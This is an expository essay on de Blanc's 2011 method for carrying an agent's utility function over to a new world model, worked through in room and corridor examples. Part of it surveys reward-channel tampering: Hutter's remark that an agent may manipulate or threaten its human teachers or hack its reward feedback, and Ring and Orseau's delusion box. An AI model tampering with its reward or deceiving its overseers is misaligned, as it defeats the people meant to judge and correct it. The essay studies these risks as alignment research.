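# Peter de Blanc's 2011 method for carrying a utility function from one world model to another

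## Goals defined inside a world model, and the answers available before 2011

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to a model of the world that it has since replaced. Peter de Blanc described the problem under that name in a short paper on the value systems of artificial agents, which he posted to the research archive arXiv on 19 May 2011. He wrote it at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had discussed related ideas in 2009 with Roko Mijic, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, and he thanks Steve Rayhawk, a researcher in the same circle, for criticism.

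De Blanc's method is for agents that choose actions using a world model and a utility function. The world model, which de Blanc calls an ontology, is a set of states that the world might be in, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The utility function gives every state a number for how good it is. For each action, the agent uses the model to work out how probable each resulting state is, then averages the states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. It takes the action with the highest average.

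In de Blanc's own example, an agent starts with classical physics, in which the world consists of atoms with positions and velocities, and its designers define a goal about temperature in terms of how fast the atoms move. Evidence later leads the agent to adopt a quantum model, which predicts better. The new model describes the world as a quantum state, which does not list atoms with definite positions and velocities. The old utility function is still well defined, but it takes classical states as inputs, and the agent no longer believes the world is in one. More observation would not help, because the function could not assign a utility to the quantum state even if the agent knew that state exactly.

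Physicists know how to recover temperature from quantum mechanics, so this would not trouble them. But neither the new model nor the old goal contains that knowledge of how the two theories correspond. Someone has to give the agent the correspondence or a procedure for finding it.

The ontological crisis arises because the agent's goal refers to states of its world model and the agent can replace that model with another. Designers could prevent this by freezing the model, but the agent could then never correct the physics it started with. The better-known option in 2011 was to define the goal without referring to states of the model.

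### A small world model in numbers

De Blanc works with finite models. In a toy example that has all their parts, a room is either cold or warm, and an agent cannot feel the temperature but can see an indicator light. Cold and warm are hidden states, which the agent has to infer. Its model of the action "heat" consists of four probabilities.

| After heating | Room was cold | Room was warm |
|---|---|---|
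| Room is cold | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Room is warm | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each column lists the probabilities of the next state given one present state, so its entries add up to 1. A table with that property is a stochastic matrix, and one that describes change over time is a transition matrix. If the agent thinks the room is 60% likely to be cold, the probability of warmth after heating is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.78. Waiting has its own matrix. If a cold room left alone warms up with probability 0.1 and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.6, the probability of warmth after waiting is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.30. With a utility of 1 for warm and 0 for cold, heating has an expected utility of 0.78 and waiting has 0.30, so the agent heats the room.

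The light enters through an observation matrix, whose columns give the probability of each observation in each hidden state.

| Light | Room is cold | Room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.9 |

After heating, the agent expects a red light with probability 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.746. If the light is red, the probability of warmth rises from 0.78 to 0.702/0.746, or about 0.94, by Bayes' rule. The light changes what the agent believes about the room but has no utility of its own.

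Suppose the agent then finds a better model with three states. The walls store heat, so a room with warm air and cold walls soon cools again, and the new model accounts for this. The utility function lists only two numbers, 0 and 1, but the new model needs three. A human reader could use the label "warm air, cold walls" to judge the middle state's utility, but the agent has only states 1, 2 and 3 and some matrices. This is the smallest version of the temperature problem. De Blanc proposes to assign utilities to the new states using further stochastic matrices, which map the states of each model to probability distributions over the states of the other.

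### Measuring how badly one model imitates another

To choose among such maps de Blanc needs a score for how well one set of probabilities stands in for another. He uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes i and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the nat (about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

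If the light is really blue half the time and red half the time, but a model gives blue a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. If the true probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives each color 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Because the result depends on which distribution is taken as the truth, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

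The divergence is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to something that happens. If the model gives blue a probability of 1 and red 0, but the light is red half the time, the second term becomes 0.5 ln(0.5/0), which is infinite. The same would be true if red turned up once in a million observations. In the opposite case, where the light is always blue but the model gives red an even chance, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A score based on KL divergence therefore penalizes a single wrong probability of zero more than any finite number of poor but nonzero estimates.

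### Goals on percepts

The established way around this difficulty was to define the goal over the agent's percepts, meaning everything it receives through its inputs, rather than inside its world model. The agent's designers fix the format of percepts in advance, and every theory of physics the agent considers has to predict those same percepts. A goal that ranks sequences of percepts therefore keeps its meaning however the world model changes.

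AIXI is the clearest case. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which Hutter (2003) sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. (De Blanc cites the text by an older title, *A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI*; the printed chapter is Hutter (2007).) The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives an input, which Hutter splits into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The agent's utility is the sum of its future rewards. Hutter explains that he expects people to be the agent's environment, and that we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

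AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every program that could be generating its inputs. It discards those that contradict the history so far and gives each remaining program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out, as Hutter acknowledges, but the definition shows why AIXI cannot have an ontological crisis. Its highest-weighted program may change from one that describes atoms to one that describes quantum fields, but the reward is still the same number in the same input channel.

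De Blanc grants that using a reward signal avoids the problem, but he rejects this approach because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is a proxy for that, and it reaches the agent through an external system that may be easier for the agent to manipulate than the world itself. He would rather write the concern for the world directly into the utility function.

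The room illustrates his point if the agent has a third action, sticking a red filter over the light, and the model has extra states for a covered light. With the filter, the room has the same 0.30 chance of being warm as if the agent waited, but the light is certain to look red. An agent whose goal is to see red prefers the filter (1) to heating (0.746), while one whose goal is a warm room still prefers heating (0.78) to the filter (0.30).

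Hutter recognized this danger. In the chapter's closing discussion, he writes that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI may hack into its reward feedback directly. He thought AIXI would probably avoid hacking its reward feedback because doing so does little for long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. This defence is weak because it works only as long as tampering endangers the agent. An agent that could secure both its hardware and its reward channel would lose nothing by tampering.

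Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized the worry later in 2011 with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The agent assigns some probability p to the box being real. If the box works, using it yields the maximum reward of 1, so the expected reward from using it is at least p. Leaving it alone yields a lower average reward if the box is real, say 0.6, and at most 1 if it is not, so the expected reward from leaving it alone is at most 0.6p + (1 − p). Using the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.71, and a curious agent can raise p towards 1 by investigating.

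Hutter's later work moves closer to de Blanc's position. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that reward maximisers have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. They propose an agent that instead learns a utility function, using the reward signal as evidence, and they constrain its actions to remove that incentive. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) no longer give reward a special role. They let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and percepts, and prove that a best policy exists.

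A utility function on histories stays valid when the physics in the agent's model changes, but it can still be incomplete. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI must consider stop making predictions after finitely many steps, and a utility function on infinite histories assigns no value to a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings of this ending. It may mean that the agent dies, in which case someone must assign utilities to the finite histories, or that the hypothesis doesn't specify what follows, in which case the agent needs a rule for deciding under ignorance. A utility function on histories also doesn't refer directly to rooms or atoms.

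### Dewey and Hibbard

Two other writers were looking for something better than a reward signal in the same year. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) was already circulating when de Blanc posted his paper. Tim Tyler called Dewey's paper one of the most important he had come across lately in a newsgroup message of 25 April 2011. Dewey argues that an agent built to collect rewards will rearrange its environment to get them, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions rather than a single fixed goal. It assigns each function a probability based on what it has observed, and maximises the average of the functions, weighted by those probabilities.

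Dewey's proposal bears on de Blanc's problem only indirectly. His candidate utility functions rank histories of interaction, so they stay defined when the agent adopts a new theory of physics. But the designers have to specify how observations count for or against each candidate. If a candidate is meant to express a concern for warm rooms, someone must still specify which histories contain warm rooms, and that depends on how the agent understands rooms.

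Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, comes much closer, although he submitted his paper in September, after de Blanc's posting, and does not cite him. Hibbard wanted agents to avoid the delusion box. His agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the states of that model. Since the agent must learn the model, the designers cannot refer to its variables when they write the goal. Instead, they write specifications, such as a description or an image of a person, and the agent looks for matching structures in the learned model.

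In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them. Its utility is 1 whenever one of its own action settings equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. During a training period, the agent learns the rules of the cycle and finds the third variable, which it needs to explain what it sees. The agent can overwrite its two observations, but Hibbard proves that it will not, because it would then miss the slips and guess the hidden variable less accurately. In a simpler example, the agent averages 0.875 per step by watching the environment and 0.5 by deluding itself.

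The proof depends on the slips because, as Hibbard notes, an agent that has learned the exact model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it and puts no extra value on accurate observation. For present purposes, the matching step is a more serious weakness. A learned model might contain no unobserved variable, or several, and then the specification doesn't identify a definite one. Hibbard acknowledges this and adds that the binding between specification and model may change as the agent learns. When no match exists, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes that the agent has a matching algorithm, and trusts designers who know the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to match their targets.

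Hibbard's agent also makes the distinction between goals on percepts and goals on states less clear. Once the designers have fixed the rule that leads from a history to a model and from the model to a utility, they have defined a utility function on histories, as Hibbard points out in reconciling his result with Ring and Orseau's. This rule distinguishes the function from a reward. For the changed model of the room, the rule would have to define "warm" when there are three states and only two old utilities, and Hibbard leaves this to the matching algorithm. De Blanc tried to derive the match from the two models alone, with no separate description of the target.

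## The 2011 proposal: two finite models and a pair of maps

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) restricts both world models to a simple form, the finite state model, so that he can match them by their structure alone. The room with the indicator light is an example. Such a model has finitely many hidden states and runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent sends one symbol from a fixed list, the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives one symbol from another fixed list. The symbol the agent receives depends only on the current state.

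De Blanc calls the agent's outputs motor symbols and its inputs sensor symbols, and writes M and S for the two lists, or alphabets. For the room, M contains "heat" and "wait" and S contains "blue" and "red". A model with n states consists of one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x (the x is a label, not a power) and one observation matrix A with a row for each sensor symbol and a column for each state. Subscripts show which model a matrix belongs to, so T₀ʰᵉᵃᵗ describes heating in the old model O₀ and A₁ describes the light in the new model O₁. Each model is a partially observable Markov decision process without rewards, and such processes are a standard tool for planning under uncertainty.

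The alphabets of commands and signals belong to the agent's body, and de Blanc considers only models that share them. The label "state 2" has meaning only within its own model, but a red light is the same signal in both models, and "heat" is the same command. Any evidence that hidden states in two models correspond must therefore come from how they respond to the same commands and which signals they produce.

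### Translation before the agent is switched on

In practice, de Blanc plans for the utility function to be translated before anyone turns the agent on, although the phrase "ontological crisis" suggests an agent that has to rescue its goal after finding its physics refuted. Programmers write down a model they understand and assign utilities to its states by hand. They also specify the other models that the agent may come to believe, perhaps concisely, as members of a family that differ in a few parameters. A program then translates the utility function to every one of those models.

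The order matters because people can only assign utilities by hand to states they understand. They will usually understand a model they designed, but may not understand one that the agent learned from experience. Translation lets them assign utilities in the model they designed and then carry those utilities over to the learned one.

An agent prepared in this way has a utility function Uᵢ for each candidate model Oᵢ, and can choose actions while it is still unsure which model is right. For each action it computes

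Σᵢ P(Oᵢ) Σₛ P(s | Oᵢ, action) Uᵢ(s),

which is the ordinary expected utility, averaged over models as well as over states. Evidence shifts the probabilities P(Oᵢ), but the utilities stay as they were on the first day. The plan does require the programmers to have listed the right model, or something close to it, in advance. An agent that invents a theory outside the list would have to run the translation itself.

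For the rest of the paper, de Blanc simplifies the problem to two models. The utility function refers to states of O₀, but the agent now believes O₁.

### Why the map runs from new to old

Mapping each old state to a single new one can fail to carry a goal forward. In the room, "cold" and "warm" would map to at most two of the three new states, leaving at least one without a utility. If the new model had fewer states than the old one, two old states with different utilities could map to the same new state, and the agent would have to choose between their utilities.

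De Blanc avoids both problems by mapping in the other direction. His φ takes a state of the new model and returns its counterpart in the old one. If U assigns utilities to old states, then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) assigns exactly one utility to each new state.

The map is also stochastic, so φ returns a probability distribution over old states rather than a single one. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is an n₀ × n₁ stochastic matrix. The translated utility of a new state s is then the average

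U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r),

where r runs over the old states and φ(r | s) is the probability that φ assigns to r. If φ sends the room's state 2 to "warm" with probability 0.9 and to "cold" with probability 0.1, and the old utilities are 1 and 0, state 2 gets a utility of 0.9. De Blanc writes only U∘φ and leaves the averaging implicit, but an agent that already ranks actions by expected utility has no other natural way to read it.

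If the map had to match each new state to a single old state, state 2 could only have a utility of 0 or 1. Averaging allows values in between, but none above the utility of the best old state or below that of the worst. So if the new model contains something better than anything the programmers had imagined, its translated utility cannot reflect how much better it is.

The probabilities in φ are weights for mixing old states to stand in for a new one, and do not describe uncertainty about the world. The agent may be sure that the room is in state 2 and still need a mixture, because no single old state behaves as state 2 does.

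### What a good map should satisfy

Any stochastic matrix of the right shape would produce a utility function, so de Blanc needs a reason to prefer one over the others. He begins with three desiderata.

φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If someone renumbers the new states, the columns of φ should be reordered to match, and each state should keep its utility. This rules out using names such as "warm air, cold walls" as hints, even when people designed the new model and gave its states informative names.

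If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of states that preserves every transition and observation probability. De Blanc expects the objection that this requirement is irrelevant, because an agent has no reason to switch to a model that is the same as its old one. He answers that few people would object to the requirement on any other ground, and that it is a special case of something more useful.

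The more useful requirement is that φ should be nearly an isomorphism whenever the models are nearly isomorphic. Suppose the agent revises the chance that heating warms a cold room from 0.70 to 0.69 and changes nothing else. The two models are no longer exactly isomorphic, but the agent still shouldn't confuse cold rooms with warm ones. De Blanc argues that this case matters because both models describe the same reality, so they can be expected to resemble it and therefore each other.

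That is a fair argument about the models' predictions, since an old model that served the agent for any length of time must have predicted many observations roughly correctly. It gives much less reason to expect similar hidden states. Classical and quantum physics agree on the readings of most thermometers, for example, but they describe the underlying states very differently. Two models with different numbers of states cannot be isomorphic, so calling them "nearly" isomorphic requires a measure of closeness, which de Blanc's criterion provides.

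### The criterion, term by term

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones. He "fancifully" calls it φ⁻¹ but warns that it may not be a true inverse, so it is written here as ψ. ψ is an n₁ × n₀ stochastic matrix, and the search adjusts φ and ψ together.

If the models are isomorphic, with φ the matching and ψ its inverse, then translating a new state into the old model with φ, carrying out action x there, and translating the result back with ψ must give the same outcome as carrying out x in the new model directly. Matrices apply from right to left, so T₁ˣ = ψT₀ˣφ. Similarly, T₀ˣ = φT₁ˣψ. Observations need only one translation because both models use the same sensor symbols. A new state must show the same light as its translation in the old model, so A₁ = A₀φ, and likewise A₀ = A₁ψ.

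When the models are not isomorphic, some of these equalities will fail, and de Blanc adds up how badly each one fails. He compares matrices column by column and sums the KL divergences of the columns. Writing D(P‖Q) for that sum, he chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

In words, the four parts measure

- how badly the old model, through the two maps, predicts where each action leads in the new one;
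- how badly it predicts what the agent observes in each new state;
- how badly the new model predicts where each action leads in the old one;
- how badly it predicts what the agent observes in each old state.

De Blanc describes this as combining KL divergence with bisimulation. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits bisimulation to Milner and Park, who developed it around 1980 in the theory of concurrent processes. De Blanc takes from it the idea that each model can simulate the other, which is looser than the standard definition.

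The formula printed in de Blanc's paper differs slightly from the version above and contains a mistake. Its observation terms compare A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, as if observations needed translating back in the same way as states. The dimensions do not match, because A₁ has one row for each sensor symbol, whereas anything that ends with a translation by φ⁻¹ has one row for each new state. In his own test case, with three sensor symbols and models of four and five states, the matrices cannot be multiplied. The version above instead follows the correct description just before the printed formula, where A₀∘φ should be close to A₁ and A₁∘φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

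Only φ enters the translated utility, so the agent can discard ψ after the search. The agent needs ψ during the search because a prediction made in the old model is a distribution over old states, which ψ must map back to new states before the agent can compare it with the new model.

If the method required only that the new model imitate the old one, some utilities would be left undetermined. Suppose the new model contained an exact copy of the old one plus some extra states that the copy never leads to. Then ψ could send every old state into the copy, and the imitation would be perfect whatever φ did with the extra states. The terms that measure how well the old model imitates the new one have a column for every new state, so they constrain φ on the extra states too.

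In each comparison, the model's own matrix counts as the true distribution and the imitation as the approximation. The whole sum is therefore infinite if an imitation assigns zero probability to even one outcome that is possible in the model it imitates. This is why ψ must also be stochastic in the room example. If it sent "cold" and "warm" to one new state each, the old model's imitation would give the third new state zero probability, although that state does occur in the new model. A reader in the 2011 discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* correctly complained that the paper does not explain the choice of this divergence. The sum at least treats the two models alike, because each serves once as the true distribution. It also weights all states equally, however rarely the agent visits them.

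### The criterion applied to the room

The room example is small enough to show how the terms conflict. The old model has two states, cold and warm. The new model has the transition probabilities below, where state 1 is cold air and cold walls, state 2 is warm air and cold walls, and state 3 is warm air and warm walls.

| Next state | Heat, from 1 | Heat, from 2 | Heat, from 3 | Wait, from 1 | Wait, from 2 | Wait, from 3 |
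|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The light depends on the air. It is red with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.9 in states 2 and 3, the same probabilities as for cold and warm rooms in the old model.

Let φ send state 1 to "cold" and state 3 to "warm". Let ψ send "cold" to state 1 and "warm" to a mixture of 40% state 2 and 60% state 3. The only number left to choose is the probability that φ sends state 2 to "warm".

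Suppose φ sends state 2 to "warm" with certainty, and the agent waits. The old model says that a warm room left alone is cold at the next step with probability 0.4 and warm with probability 0.6. Translating back with ψ turns this into 0.4 for state 1, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for state 2 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for state 3. The new model's own figures are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.24) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.36) ≈ 0.23 nats.

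The old model predicts that the room will hold its heat because it cannot represent cold walls. If φ sends state 2 to "cold" instead, the imitation becomes 0.9, 0.04 and 0.06, and the divergence falls to 0.20 nats. Judged by waiting alone, state 2 is therefore slightly more like a cold room than a warm one. The light is strong evidence for the opposite match, because treating state 2 as warm predicts the light exactly, while treating it as cold gives a divergence of 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.15 nats.

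Repeating the calculation for every column gives the following totals, in nats.

| Probability that φ sends state 2 to "warm" | Old model predicts new transitions | Old model predicts new observations | New model predicts old transitions | New model predicts old observations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 0 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.93 |
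| 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

In the bottom row, the new model reproduces the old one exactly. Combining states 2 and 3 in the proportions that ψ uses gives the old probabilities for heating, waiting and the light. All the remaining error comes from reproducing the new model from the old one, which has only two states and so has no separate states for 2 and 3.

With the rest of both maps held fixed, the total is lowest when φ sends state 2 to "warm" with a probability of about 0.91, rather than with certainty. Even a small probability of "cold" improves the prediction about waiting. At first it adds almost nothing to the divergence elsewhere, because the divergence is flat around a perfect match and rises only slowly as the match gets worse. A full search would also vary the other entries of φ and ψ and might give somewhat different numbers.

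With this φ, the translated utilities are 0 for state 1, 0.91 for state 2 and 1 for state 3. From state 2, heating has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88, and waiting has 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so the agent heats the room, as its designers would want. The value of 0.91 is harder to defend. If the designers cared about warm air, state 2 should have a utility of 1. The criterion assigns it less because a room with cold walls cools quickly, but the agent's planning already takes that into account. If by "warm" the designers meant a room that tends to stay warm, 0.91 might be too high. The old model doesn't distinguish these two meanings, and neither does the criterion, which balances prediction errors without using the utilities.

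### Searching for the maps

De Blanc uses hill climbing to search for the best φ and ψ, and gives no formula for them. The search starts from a guess, makes a small change, keeps it if it improves the result, and repeats until no small change helps. Stochastic maps suit this search because their entries can change by small amounts, whereas a map that sends each state to a single counterpart can change only by switching a state to a different counterpart.

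The search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. If either φ or ψ is fixed, the sum is a convex function of the other, so any local minimum is also global. But the formula multiplies the two maps together, and a product of this kind can have several local minima when both maps vary at once. De Blanc's program, started from random values, found several, and he kept the best of ten runs. A better search might therefore find a different φ, with different utilities for the new states, even though the models and the criterion had not changed.

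Size is the larger obstacle. Each column must add up to 1, so the two maps together contain 2n₀n₁ − n₀ − n₁ free numbers. That is 7 for the room and about two million for two models with a thousand states each. A thousand states is very few, since twenty yes-or-no facts about a room already give more than a million combinations. If both models had that many states, φ alone would have about a trillion entries.

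De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it applies only to a certain class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. His motivating example lies outside that class, because neither classical nor quantum physics, as physicists write them, has a finite list of states. He tried the criterion on a single case, a corridor that turns out to be one square longer than the agent believed. He hoped the paper would prompt other people to work on ontological crises rather than settle the question.

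## The corridor test

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor four cells long. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into the wall at either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities of (0, 0, 0, 1) from left to right. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

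De Blanc writes that the agent should intuitively still stand at the right end. "Stretching plausibility a bit", he would also accept the cell one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him. Stopping one step short makes sense if the designers really wanted the agent three steps from the left wall. In the old corridor, the cell three steps from the left wall is the right end, so the two goals have identical utilities, and no method that starts from those utilities can tell them apart.

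Every move in either corridor has one certain outcome, and every cell has one certain sensor reading, so the KL divergence is easy to compute. It is −ln q, where q is the probability that an imitation gives to the outcome that is certain in the model it imitates.

### The maps that the search found

The best of de Blanc's ten hill-climbing runs produced the following φ, which he prints to three significant figures. Each column shows how φ translates one cell of the new corridor.

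| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ matches the ends to the ends and their neighbours to their neighbours, and it splits the middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The return map ψ matches the cells less neatly.

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
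|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Some columns add up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

Given this ψ, φ must split new cell 3 between old cells 2 and 3. If φ sent new cell 3 to old cell 2 alone, a move left would lead to old cell 1, which ψ sends back to new cell 1. But the agent would be in new cell 2, which would have probability zero, so the criterion would be infinite. Sending new cell 3 to old cell 3 alone would also make the criterion infinite, because the same problem occurs when the agent moves right.

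### Two goals translated by hand

When a goal assigns utility 1 to one old cell and 0 to the rest, its translation is that cell's row of φ. For the right end, this is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). De Blanc reports that the agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor.

De Blanc does not test a goal in the corridor's interior. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent in old cell 2, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). The second row of φ translates this to about (0, 1, 0.50, 0, 0). Old cell 2 was one step from the left wall and two from the right. In the new corridor, cell 2 is one step from the left wall and cell 3 is two steps from the right. The translated goal assigns cell 2 a utility of about 1 and cell 3 about half that.

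The half marks can change what the agent does. Away from the walls, every command moves the agent, so it cannot stay in cell 2. In the old corridor, it could step back and forth between cell 2 and either neighbor and get a utility of 1 on every second step. In the new corridor, alternating between cells 2 and 3 averages 0.75 per step, while alternating between cells 2 and 1 averages only 0.5, so the agent has a reason to keep to the right that its designers did not give it.

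### How well the maps fit

De Blanc does not give the criterion's value for these maps, but it can be computed from the printed matrices if the observation terms are corrected so that their dimensions match. For example, when the agent is in cell 3 of the new model and moves right, predicting the result with the old model takes three steps.

1. φ translates new cell 3 into old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and old cell 3 with probability 0.496.
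2. Moving right takes old cell 2 to old cell 3, and old cell 3 to old cell 4.
3. ψ sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, and old cell 4 to new cell 5 with certainty.

The agent actually arrives in new cell 4. The prediction gives this a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, so the divergence is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02 nats. The most probable outcome in the prediction is new cell 5, at 0.496, which would require the agent to jump two cells at once. The prediction also gives a 0.14 probability that the agent doesn't move.

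The same calculation for every cell and both commands gives these divergences, in nats.

| Command | From new 1 | From new 2 | From new 3 | From new 4 | From new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Right | 0.34 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |

The worst predictions are for moves into the middle cell, because ψ never gives that cell a probability above 0.283. Altogether, the old model's predictions of the new model's movements add about 5.3 nats to the criterion. Predictions in the other direction add 1.56 nats and the sensor readings add only 0.02, for a total of about 6.9 nats.

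For comparison, maps that carry no information, where φ and ψ spread every cell evenly over the other corridor, score about 36 nats. So the search found most of the structure that the two corridors share. But no pair of maps could score zero, because four states would have to reproduce the behaviour of five distinguishable cells.

### Round trips

De Blanc also applies the two maps in turn, in both orders. A perfect round trip would return every cell to itself, so its matrix would be the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. He finds that both round-trip matrices are close to the identity and concludes that "we can nearly recover our initial information".

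That is fair for the trip from the old corridor to the new one and back, φψ, whose diagonal is 1, 0.851, 0.856, 1. But his printed matrix wrongly gives a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 returns as old cell 1, which makes the column add up to 1.136. Multiplying the printed φ and ψ gives about 0.001 instead. A misplaced decimal point, 0.137 for 0.00137, would explain the error.

Mapping the new corridor to the old one and back, ψφ, returns an agent to its starting cell much less reliably than de Blanc suggests. The probabilities of return for cells 1 to 5, which form the diagonal of ψφ, are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. An agent that starts in cell 3 is more likely to end up in cell 2 (probability 0.36) or cell 4 (0.35) than back in cell 3. The loss is greatest at this middle cell because it has no counterpart in the old model.

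A better search could not have fixed this, because the diagonals of φψ and ψφ always have the same sum. φψ has only four diagonal entries, none of which can exceed 1, so the five diagonal entries of ψφ, which are for the new corridor, can add up to at most 4. Here they add up to 3.71.

### Other maps with the same score

De Blanc describes only the best of the local optima his program found. Working through the criterion by hand shows why the others matter.

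De Blanc's maps can be improved slightly. The corridor is symmetrical, but ψ isn't quite. It sends old cell 2 to new cell 1 with probability 0.014, while the mirror-image probability, from old cell 3 to new cell 5, is zero. The search seems to have stopped a little early. Suppose φ splits new cell 3 evenly between old cells 2 and 3, and ψ sends each of those old cells to new cell 3 with probability 0.29 and to its own counterpart with probability 0.71. The score then falls from 6.88 to 6.79 nats, and the translated goals hardly change.

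But at least two other pairs of maps also score exactly 6.79. One of them splits new cell 4 instead of new cell 3. New cells 1, 2 and 3 match old cells 1, 2 and 3, new cell 5 matches old cell 4, and φ divides new cell 4 equally between old cells 3 and 4. Those two old cells each give new cell 4 a probability of 0.29 under ψ, as before. This makes the sensor predictions worse by 1.04 nats, because the mixture that stands for new cell 4 shows "right end" half the time, while an agent there would see "neither". The movement predictions improve by exactly the same amount, because moves right from old cells 3 and 4 both end in old cell 4. The other pair is the mirror image and splits new cell 2.

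| New cell that φ splits | Goal: old right end | Goal: old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

De Blanc's answer for his own goal still holds, since the right end is the best cell in every row. The cell one step short of the end, which was his less plausible answer, gets a utility of 0.5 when φ splits new cell 4. The choice of map matters more for the goal of standing in old cell 2. New cell 3 is better than new cell 2, half as good, or worthless, depending on which cell φ splits, and the criterion gives no reason to choose among the three.

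A program minimising the corrected criterion would therefore pick its "best" run partly by how precisely each run had converged. De Blanc's program may have avoided the tie. It cannot have used the misprinted observation terms, and if it gave the sensor more weight, it would favour the map he reports.

### What the sensor contributes

If the agent were blind, the criterion would have only the movement terms, and a map that merges new cells 4 and 5, sending both to old cell 4, would have a lower (better) score. With the best ψ for this map (old cell 3 divides 3 to 1 between new cells 3 and 4, and old cell 4 divides evenly between new cells 4 and 5), the score is 5.02 nats, well below 6.79. The goal of standing at the right end would become (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the agent would value being one step from the end as much as being at the end. The mirror-image map, which merges new cells 1 and 2,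 also scores 5.02 but translates the same goal to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). A blind agent's goal could thus depend on which of two equally good maps the search happened to find.

The sensor rules out both mergers because the ends look different from the middle. An agent in new cell 4 sees "neither", which it could never see in old cell 4, so merging new cells 4 and 5 makes the criterion infinite. The ends need not look different from each other. If both gave the same reading, the three tied maps would keep their scores, because the commands "left" and "right" already distinguish the ends.

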